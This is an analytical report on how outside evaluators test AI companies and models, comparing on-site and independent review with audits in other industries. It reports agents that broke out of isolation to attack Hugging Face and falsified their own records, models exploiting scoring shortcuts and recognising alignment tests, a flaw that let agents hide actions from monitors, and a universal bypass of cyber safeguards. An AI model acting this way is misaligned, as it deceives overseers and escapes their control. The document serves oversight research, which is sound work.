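The Forum suggests giving red-teamers a list of the weaknesses the company already knows about, so that they don't waste effort finding them again. This makes sense if the aim is to find as many new weaknesses as possible. But it prevents an overseer from estimating how many weaknesses both teams missed, because that estimate depends on how many weaknesses both teams found independently.

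Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses and the company knows about 12. Outsiders who see the company's list can spend all their time looking for others, and they find 6 of the remaining 8, bringing the total found to 18. But the two teams didn't find any of the same weaknesses independently, so they have no overlap from which to estimate how many remain. If the outsiders work without the list, they may find 10, of which the company already knew 6. The two teams have then found 16, but the overlap gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, suggesting that about 4 remain.

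A company could get most of both benefits by handing over the list halfway through. The estimate would still be rough, because weaknesses in a model are harder to count than pressure sores. Two teams may describe the same weakness in different words, or count ten versions of one trick as ten weaknesses.

Outside evaluators who use a developer's tools can also end up testing models the way the developer does. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it advises evaluators on how to get the best performance out of its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its coding tool. This should keep them from underestimating a model because they set it up badly. However, if OpenAI's advice omits some way of using the model, evaluators who rely on that advice will probably miss it too.

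Re-running a company's tests has a similar limit. The Forum reports that replication often exposes scoring mistakes or results that depend on small changes in wording. But if a biology test measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, a second team that runs it perfectly will get the same misleading result.

### What outsiders found before release

OpenAI's 2026 playbook describes several tests by outsiders. In one, the UK institute tested the safeguards that should stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts found a single attack method that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The account is more believable because the result reflects badly on OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own staff had already found something similar. Using OpenAI's requests made the result easy to interpret, but it also meant that this part of the test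 could not expose a type of harmful request that OpenAI had not thought of.

METR tested GPT-5.4 to find the longest task it could reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. When people reviewed the successful runs, they found that the model had sometimes scored by exploiting a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR was correcting its own estimate, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI missed anything.

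Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose if a high score might lead OpenAI to retrain it or hold it back. The model's answers were almost all correct, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In 52 percent of the runs with this threat, the reasoning showed at least moderate signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), compared with 0 percent of the runs without the threat.

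This resembles the Hawthorne effect, except that the model, rather than a person, may behave differently when observed. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt them. Apollo could notice the problem only with access to the model's reasoning, which did not require working at OpenAI's offices.

Test results depend on the evaluator's effort as well as her access to the model. OpenAI cites a UK institute's test of hacking skill in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved its performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. An evaluator with too little time or computing power will therefore underestimate some models, whether she works alone or with the company.

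The American institute, CAISI, also tests models with OpenAI and has evaluated DeepSeek's models. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, classifies the DeepSeek evaluation as one whose conclusions don't depend on undisclosed facts. He classifies dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK institute differently, because the testers keep some of their own evidence private. Readers can check less of those reports, no matter how independent the testers were.

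### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Each company tested remotely, with some of the other's safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported, for example, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to go along with simulated misuse. The published results don't show how much of this OpenAI already knew.

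This was close to an independent repeat review, since each model went through a second set of tests that its developer had not designed. As rivals, the companies also had no client to please. But each knew the other was about to report publicly on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. They may also share some blind spots, because people in the same field read the same research and worry about the same risks.

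### Testing the systems that watch AI agents

AI companies use their own models internally as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they run monitoring systems to catch misbehavior. Outsiders can't test these systems without the company's cooperation. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood.

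METR reports that both exercises found "novel" weaknesses, "several" at Anthropic and "a number" at OpenAI. "Novel" presumably means that the companies had not known about the weaknesses, but it could mean that they were new to researchers in general.

If METR is right, one or two outsiders found weaknesses in three weeks that the companies' own staff had missed. This is some of the best evidence for close access, because the alternative was no outside test. It doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

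For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside a company might act against the company's wishes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without people knowing.

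METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies "had no editorial control". An evaluator who sees four companies can notice that one lacks a safeguard the others have, much as the NRC used cracks at one nuclear plant to decide which others needed checking. But METR deliberately made it very hard for readers of the public version to compare the companies, as Buck notes.

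### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, which makes this the clearest case of co-located review among the AI tests described here.

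METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, and OpenAI set the dates to cover, June 26 to July 13. The questions left out how training had produced the agents' behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They interviewed nine researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

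About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them.

METR doesn't say which of its findings were new to OpenAI, whose own investigation was still under way. OpenAI's report also drew partly on METR's work, so the two reports are not independent.

However, METR found a gap in the evidence OpenAI had given it. On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and OpenAI later increased this to about 285. OpenAI had picked the records by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find out which agent had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three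 of those to an agent in their records.

This is the same idea as the disease-monitoring design described earlier, in which a random second sample shows how incomplete the first list is. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen. It repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the records covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied many more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR estimated from a new random sample that these covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

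The larger set changed what the investigators found. They did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The investigators eventually found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 records, about 7 percent, although all the cases they saw were small tests.

Working with OpenAI's staff helped in this case. The outsiders designed a check that OpenAI could repeat on a larger scale, and OpenAI responded by giving them more data. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have published a much less complete account, but the decision to invite them back was OpenAI's.

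Working this closely also had drawbacks, as OpenAI had some control over METR's public report. The company could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had more than 100. Its feedback also led METR to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR states that, apart from redactions it flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

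METR also admits that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR is unusually frank about this pressure, which affected how it reported its findings rather than whether it noticed them. Redwood may feel less of it. In a discussion of outside assessments, Buck wrote that losing official relationships with AI companies would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence.

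The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading, because the records were far too long for three people to read. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose. A second team that used another company's model would be less likely to miss the same things.

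Six days was also short for a full investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges such an investigation, including what in the training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

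### What more access can add

Nobody knows how much any of these outsiders missed, but researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting a problem themselves.

In an exercise published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated scoring system used in training, even where users would want something else. Four teams that did not know the objective then looked for it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data found it. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it.

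This suggests that access helps, but one failure is weak evidence. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams had to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The exercise also varied what the teams could examine, not whether they worked beside the people who built the model.

More material doesn't always help. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared how automated auditors, which are AI models that test other models, performed with different background material. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 tried to get a DeepSeek model to cheat for a higher score. The average rating for cheating was 1.7 when the auditor had no extra material, 1.4 when it had code and 4.8 when it had transcripts. When Grok tested another copy of Grok for willingness to help with harmful requests, the average was 6.5 without extra material, 3.8 with code and 5.0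 with transcripts. Each average comes from only about 20 runs, but the kind of material seems to matter more than the amount.

Using several separate auditors can also help. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that the auditors' pooled reports identified more sabotage than a single report did, if someone could pick out the correct diagnoses.

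### Close access or distance

Supporters of close access can point to things outsiders would not have seen from a distance. Apollo's doubts about GPT-5.5 came from reading the model's reasoning. METR could not have tested the monitoring systems without the companies' help, and its account of the Hugging Face attack improved each time METR went back. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company's staff know its systems and how it developed them, so outsiders who can question the staff should waste less time.

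The argument for independent review is mainly about who chooses the methods and who controls the report. The Forum, although its members are AI companies, accepts that outsiders using their own methods can challenge assumptions the internal team no longer notices. METR's remarks on its judgement calls show that a good relationship with a company can affect what an evaluator writes. The UK institute argued that having no conflict of interest gives evaluators legitimacy, including when they choose which risks to test for.

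These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A company can let outsiders read a model's reasoning without also choosing their tests or approving their report. In practice, access often comes with such control because the company wants to protect its secrets. Some control over publication is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't have to extend to the report's emphasis and tone.

None of the tests described here compares joint with independent testing of the same model. The UK institute and Apollo both tested GPT-5.5 but looked for different things. The Hugging Face investigators had no second team working separately on the same records.

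To compare joint and independent testing fairly, researchers could hide, say, 20 faults in a model and randomly assign half the teams to work alone and half to work with company staff who don't know where the faults are. Every team would get the same access and time. Since the researchers would know all the faults, they could count the ones each team missed and check whether joint teams were more likely than independent teams to miss the same faults as the staff.

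## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. An embedded evaluator would stay on, much as resident examiners do at large banks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to host such a team and urged his rivals to do the same, and OpenAI soon agreed.

### What the evaluators would do

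In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Embedded evaluators are the first step of his plan. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He considers the evaluators essential for verifying any such promises, since a company that slows down will want to know that its rivals have too.

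The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models behave as intended. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that the evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

They would also examine how the company trains its models, which outside testers rarely see. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei partly blamed Anthropic's incidents on broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out. An evaluator who is there during training has a chance to find such an environment early, while someone who tests the finished model may see only the bad behaviour.

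Infobae reports that the evaluators would get a desk, a badge, a company computer and about the same permissions as the internal teams that assess risk. They could talk to staff directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

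Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. However, a bank examiner reports to a government agency that can restrict what the bank does, whereas the embedded evaluators would report mainly to the public and could not order the company to change anything. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

### Anthropic's evaluators

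Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. They had not yet settled what Faculty would see or how it would report.

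METR was the first to get employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic reports that if a question of risk depends on details of the architecture, Anthropic will generally try to share them after an internal review.

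This is a large change from METR's earlier reviews, which relied mostly on what Anthropic sent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence METR read for one of them: five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of its risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An embedded team can look for documents it would not have known to ask for.

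But even with the new access, METR will probably not see anything that Anthropic's managers keep from their own risk teams, so both will miss the same problem.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

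### OpenAI's pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

OpenAI took longer than Anthropic to name its outside assessors. In October, it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with them and would give details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

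OpenAI made that statement during a dispute over three employees it had just fired, who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the fear would be a problem for an embedded evaluator, because one of the main reasons to work inside a company is that staff can share things that aren't in the files.

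### The dispute over publication

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators editorial freedom, but on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

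Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It said it reserved the right to approve reports only if the evaluator was new. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions.

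The final terms for METR are close to what Amodei promised. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, which Clubic says the two sides fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than those METR had in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public.

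The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable, because evaluators may work for several rivals and are targets for hackers. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Making evaluators use Anthropic's computers should reduce this risk.

Other precautions could make the evaluators miss more. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work. An engineer may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked for private staff interviews. Reuters says the negotiators also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to compare companies. Anthropic already separates its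 METR team from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

### What a good audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes how outsiders should audit leading AI companies. It came out in January 2026, eight months before Amodei's essay, and includes most of the features of embedded evaluation, such as access to secrets, interviews with staff and attention to the whole company instead of one model at a time. Three of the contributors work at METR, and METR's terms with Anthropic may resemble the paper for that reason.

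Brundage and colleagues use four "AI Assurance Levels" to grade how much confidence a reader can have in an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for leading AI systems in general, and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

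The table compares the paper's demands with METR's arrangement and with what OpenAI said in September and October 2026.

| | Brundage and colleagues ask for | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Model internals, training, use of computing power, governance records and staff, as the audit requires | About the same as internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Employee-like, with scope and access agreed before testing |
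| Methods | Auditors set the criteria and can adjust the scope | Evaluators control methods and criteria | Assessors disclose their methods |
| Publication | The company can correct factual errors but not influence conclusions | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Assessors control their findings, OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Choice of auditor | Standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable one | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chooses |
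| Money | Disclosure of financial ties, and new ways to pay | METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses free computing | Unsettled |

METR's access looks closer to level 2 than level 1, but to qualify for a level, METR also has to use that access to check Anthropic's statements instead of relying on them. METR can't reach level 4 for now, partly because six people can't search everything in a large company.

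The paper mentions on-site work mainly as a way to protect secrets, since a few auditors can read sensitive material at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. It doesn't treat a permanent on-site presence as necessary. But it also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models, so it recommends continuous monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. A team based at the company is well placed to do both.

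Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could take away an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. They also want companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for public analyses of how good the audits are. The companies' pledges don't include these measures.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

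Critics' most common objection is that the companies choose their own examiners. In Faculty's case, Anthropic also pays the examiner. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that when Anthropic announced this funding, it said that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat trial gives some support to pooled funding.

Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Faculty would fail that test. Anthropic's own test rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially, and Faculty might pass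 it because Accenture is a large firm with many other clients. But a firm can be reluctant to upset a valuable partner even if it doesn't depend on that partner financially.

METR, which refuses money from AI companies, received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Some critics still doubt its independence. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's claim that METR depends on charities linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos did not verify the claim, and Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile commentary, focuses on personal ties. METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate and colleague of Amodei.

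None of this shows that METR has missed a problem or softened a finding. People who can assess advanced AI are scarce, and many of them have studied or worked together, so a rule against all personal ties might leave no one qualified. Financial ties are easier to deal with. If a donor's wealth rises with Anthropic's value, readers should know, even if METR's staff never think about it. The disclosure that Brundage and colleagues want could cover such cases.

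METR's conduct is better evidence than its connections, but there are few examples of it so far. In late October, the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. A deferential reviewer and a tough one could both have reached that conclusion.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. If they can't take money from AI companies and governments don't fund them, they will depend on a few donors.

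### How much an evaluator can learn

Supporters of embedded evaluation point out that AI companies can't publish everything. Anthropic says that some details of its safety work would help malicious actors and that others, such as information about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator can read this material and tell the public what it implies. Brundage and colleagues make the same argument and add that much of the material would take an expert to interpret anyway.

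Even experts have trouble interpreting the results of AI evaluations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to know whether test results are very informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, called the situation "a mess" and said that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex.

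This is a strong objection to relying on tests of a model's behaviour, but it applies less to the rest of an embedded evaluator's work. An evaluator with access to a company's records and staff can find out whether it ran a safety test it says it ran, or whether managers overruled someone who wanted to delay a release. This is roughly what a financial auditor does, and it doesn't require a mature science of AI. She could still find that the company's promises were too weak, even after verifying that it kept them all.

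Infobae objects instead that letting outsiders watch is not the same as slowing down. Amodei would presumably agree, since he proposes limits on pace as a separate step. But Anthropic has committed on its own only to the evaluators, while the limits depend on other companies and governments.

### Rules that call for outside audits

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep this promise with either resident or visiting evaluators. CNBC reported in October that it was still unclear who should fund the evaluators, how much they should see and whom they should report to.

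The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and don't find one. The company selects the evaluator, who does not have to work on site. The AI Act separately allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission could use this power for repeat reviews, although the law doesn't require it to do so routinely.

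Illinois's SB 315 calls for outside audits. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentioned Anthropic's support for the measure and called for mandatory testing and auditing. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, which may keep out unqualified people but can't show how much a registered auditor misses.

Congress could override such state rules. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have replaced much state law. Thezvi thought the draft had some stronger provisions than a rival bill, but that it overrode so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

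Anthropic has also proposed federal rules that would give the largest developers six months to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. Faculty would be unlikely to qualify, since Anthropic pays it. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

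*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists testing and auditing as one element of future legislation and embedded evaluators as another. Amodei apparently doesn't expect embedded evaluators to replace testing and auditing.

The rating system could be the most useful of these ideas, but only if the agency in charge based its ratings on independent repeat reviews, not on how many problems each evaluator reported.

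## What the cases share, and what carries over to AI audits

No single industry's evidence is enough to determine whether co-located review misses more problems, because each industry kept different records. The table lists each case's comparison, its result, and the most plausible other explanation for that result.

| Case | Form of co-location | Audited party | Comparison available | Result | Strongest rival explanation |
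|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes, 1998–99 | Accompanied review | State inspectors | Repeat surveys, mostly of other homes | Federal staff found something more serious in 69% of repeat surveys and 1% of accompanied ones | Observers watched only part of the survey and kept no list of their own |
| Hospitals, fiscal 2019 | Accompanied review, in pilots | Private accreditors | Repeat surveys, but no published count of misses from the pilots | Accreditors missed something serious in 42% of repeat surveys | Some problems arose after the accreditor left |
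| Food plants, 1998 | Accompanied review | State inspectors | Repeat inspections, some under the same contracts | 3 deficiencies in 65 repeat audits, none in 41 joint ones | Chance, or two weak state programmes |
| Defence contractors, 2000s | Resident auditors | Contractors | An audit office away from the contractors | Both kinds of office dropped findings | Shared management and pressure to finish |
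| Davis-Besse nuclear plant | Resident inspectors | Plant owner | None | Corrosion went undetected for at least four years | Inspectors did not know what the signs meant |
| Large banks | Resident examiners | Banks | None | Foreign supervisors advised moving examiners out | Regulators were slow to act on problems that examiners had reported |
| Gujarat factories | Short visits in both groups | Factories and their private auditors | Random assignment, with rechecks | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% | Four changes came at once |
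| Restaurants and device plants | Return visits | Restaurants and manufacturers | New inspectors against returning ones | New inspectors reported more, or predicted recalls better | Places with returning inspectors may differ |
| AI companies, 2026 | Joint testing and on-site investigation | AI companies | None | Outsiders found new weaknesses | Any extra testers might have found them |

Only the nursing-home, hospital, food and Gujarat figures measure missed problems, because in those cases someone checked the same place again. Of these, only the nursing-home and food figures compare co-located checks with independent ones, and the food audits found too few faults to show a difference. The nursing-home gap is large, but the co-located and independent checkers also had different jobs, which may explain part of the gap.

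The defence, nuclear, bank and AI cases illustrate how reviewers find, overlook or drop problems, but can't show how often they do so. The studies of returning inspectors count reports and recalls, which are only indirect signs of missed problems.

In 2005, GAO reported that inspectors in five large states were citing significantly fewer serious deficiencies in nursing homes than before. However, 8 to 33 percent of federal repeat surveys in those states found serious deficiencies that the inspectors had missed, so the decline did not necessarily mean that the homes had improved. If an embedded evaluator reports fewer problems at an AI company each year, the public will need a similar check to tell whether the company has improved.

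### Testing a model and judging an inspector

Federal observers in nursing homes were judging state inspectors. An AI evaluator often tests the product herself, so her position is closer to the state inspector's. The nursing-home result therefore doesn't imply that she would miss more problems at the company's offices than at her own.

The result applies more directly when outsiders judge the company's own testing, as in a methodology review, or when a regulator checks the evaluators. Watching people test a model for a week reveals little about what they miss when no observer is present.

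The main objection to repeat checks is also weaker for AI. A nursing home or factory may change between visits, but a company can save a copy of a model and give the same copy to two teams a month apart. The teams' results can still differ by chance, because a model may respond differently each time. If a fault shows up in 5 percent of attempts, the chance of missing it in 20 attempts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that testing several interacting agents instead of a single model adds many more sources of variation.

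The objection still applies to everything around the model. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood tested it in the summer of 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators assessed the system as it existed up to July 21, the day they started. A second team could repeat their work only if OpenAI had kept that version.

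### Access

Access is the best argument for working on site, and that argument is stronger in AI than in most of the older industries. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter the premises. Outside auditors of AI had struggled to get similar access.

Much of the evidence exists only inside the company. For a review of an early Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR noted that a later report relied heavily on Anthropic's own research tests and on internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work. In the OpenAI exercise, the two testers could read internal code, and CNA reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The testers would have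 had little chance of finding it from outside.

But an evaluator can have good access without working on site. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet, and OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test. METR's team inside Anthropic can publish without approval, so an on-site evaluator can have more freedom to publish than a remote one.

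Records are also less useful if the audited system can change them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, propose grading evidence by who could have altered it without detection. An AI agent's own account of its actions would get the lowest grade. Some agents involved in the Hugging Face attack did falsify their records. METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

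### Attention, scope, familiarity and payment

The Hawthorne effect probably carries over to AI audits, since staff may well be more careful when an evaluator is around. If the evaluator is embedded, the benefit could last as long as she stays. Companies may also watch the evaluators. CNA reports that OpenAI had both outside testers accompanied on site.

Control over scope matters at least as much in AI as elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. But independence doesn't guarantee a good choice of scope. Raji and colleagues give the example of NIST, the US government's standards institute, which regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems. For years it did not measure differences between demographic groups, so it missed that some systems were up to 100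 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Outside researchers who had chosen a different question drew attention to the problem.

The evidence on familiarity probably carries over to embedded evaluators, who will see the same staff every day. Rotating the evaluators would help, but few people are qualified to replace them. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

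In AI audits, the model can also become familiar with the evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that models may behave more safely because they learned about evaluations in training. An evaluator who reuses published questions could get better results every year from models that are no safer in ordinary use. A new evaluator would not solve this unless she also used new questions.

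The evidence on payment carries over to AI audits with one reservation. Many auditors in Gujarat probably made up their readings, and there is no sign that AI evaluators do that. A paid AI evaluator seems more likely to choose an easier test or soften a sentence, which rechecking the numbers would not reveal. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic, which pays for Accenture's work, is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. If paid and self-funded evaluators examined the same model, comparing their reports might give some indication of how payment affects them, but with so few evaluators, that effect would be hard to separate from differences in skill.

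### Shared misses

Shared misses may be a bigger problem in AI than in older industries, because reviewers increasingly use AI models to do the reviewing. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an auditing model from the same family as the audited one will tend to have the same blind spots. They use a formula from survey sampling to work out how many independent reviewers a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

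Here n is the number of reviewers, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0.5, five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more reviewers can never raise that above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges.

More variety can still help. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor never flagged 57 of 110 defects in code. With six model families and forty readings, that number fell to 32, though some of the improvement may have come from the extra readings rather than the variety.

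Two raters thought most of the defects the auditor missed involved behaviour that the code's specification didn't define, although one of them gave the same answer on only 7 of 11 repeated items. A second reviewer is little help when the standard itself is unclear, as with the federal rules for nursing homes.

### Models that recognise a test

An inspector can visit a factory unannounced, but it is harder to test a model without giving it signs that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

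Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and coding sessions. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. But the researchers asked the models to judge, so the scores don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted.

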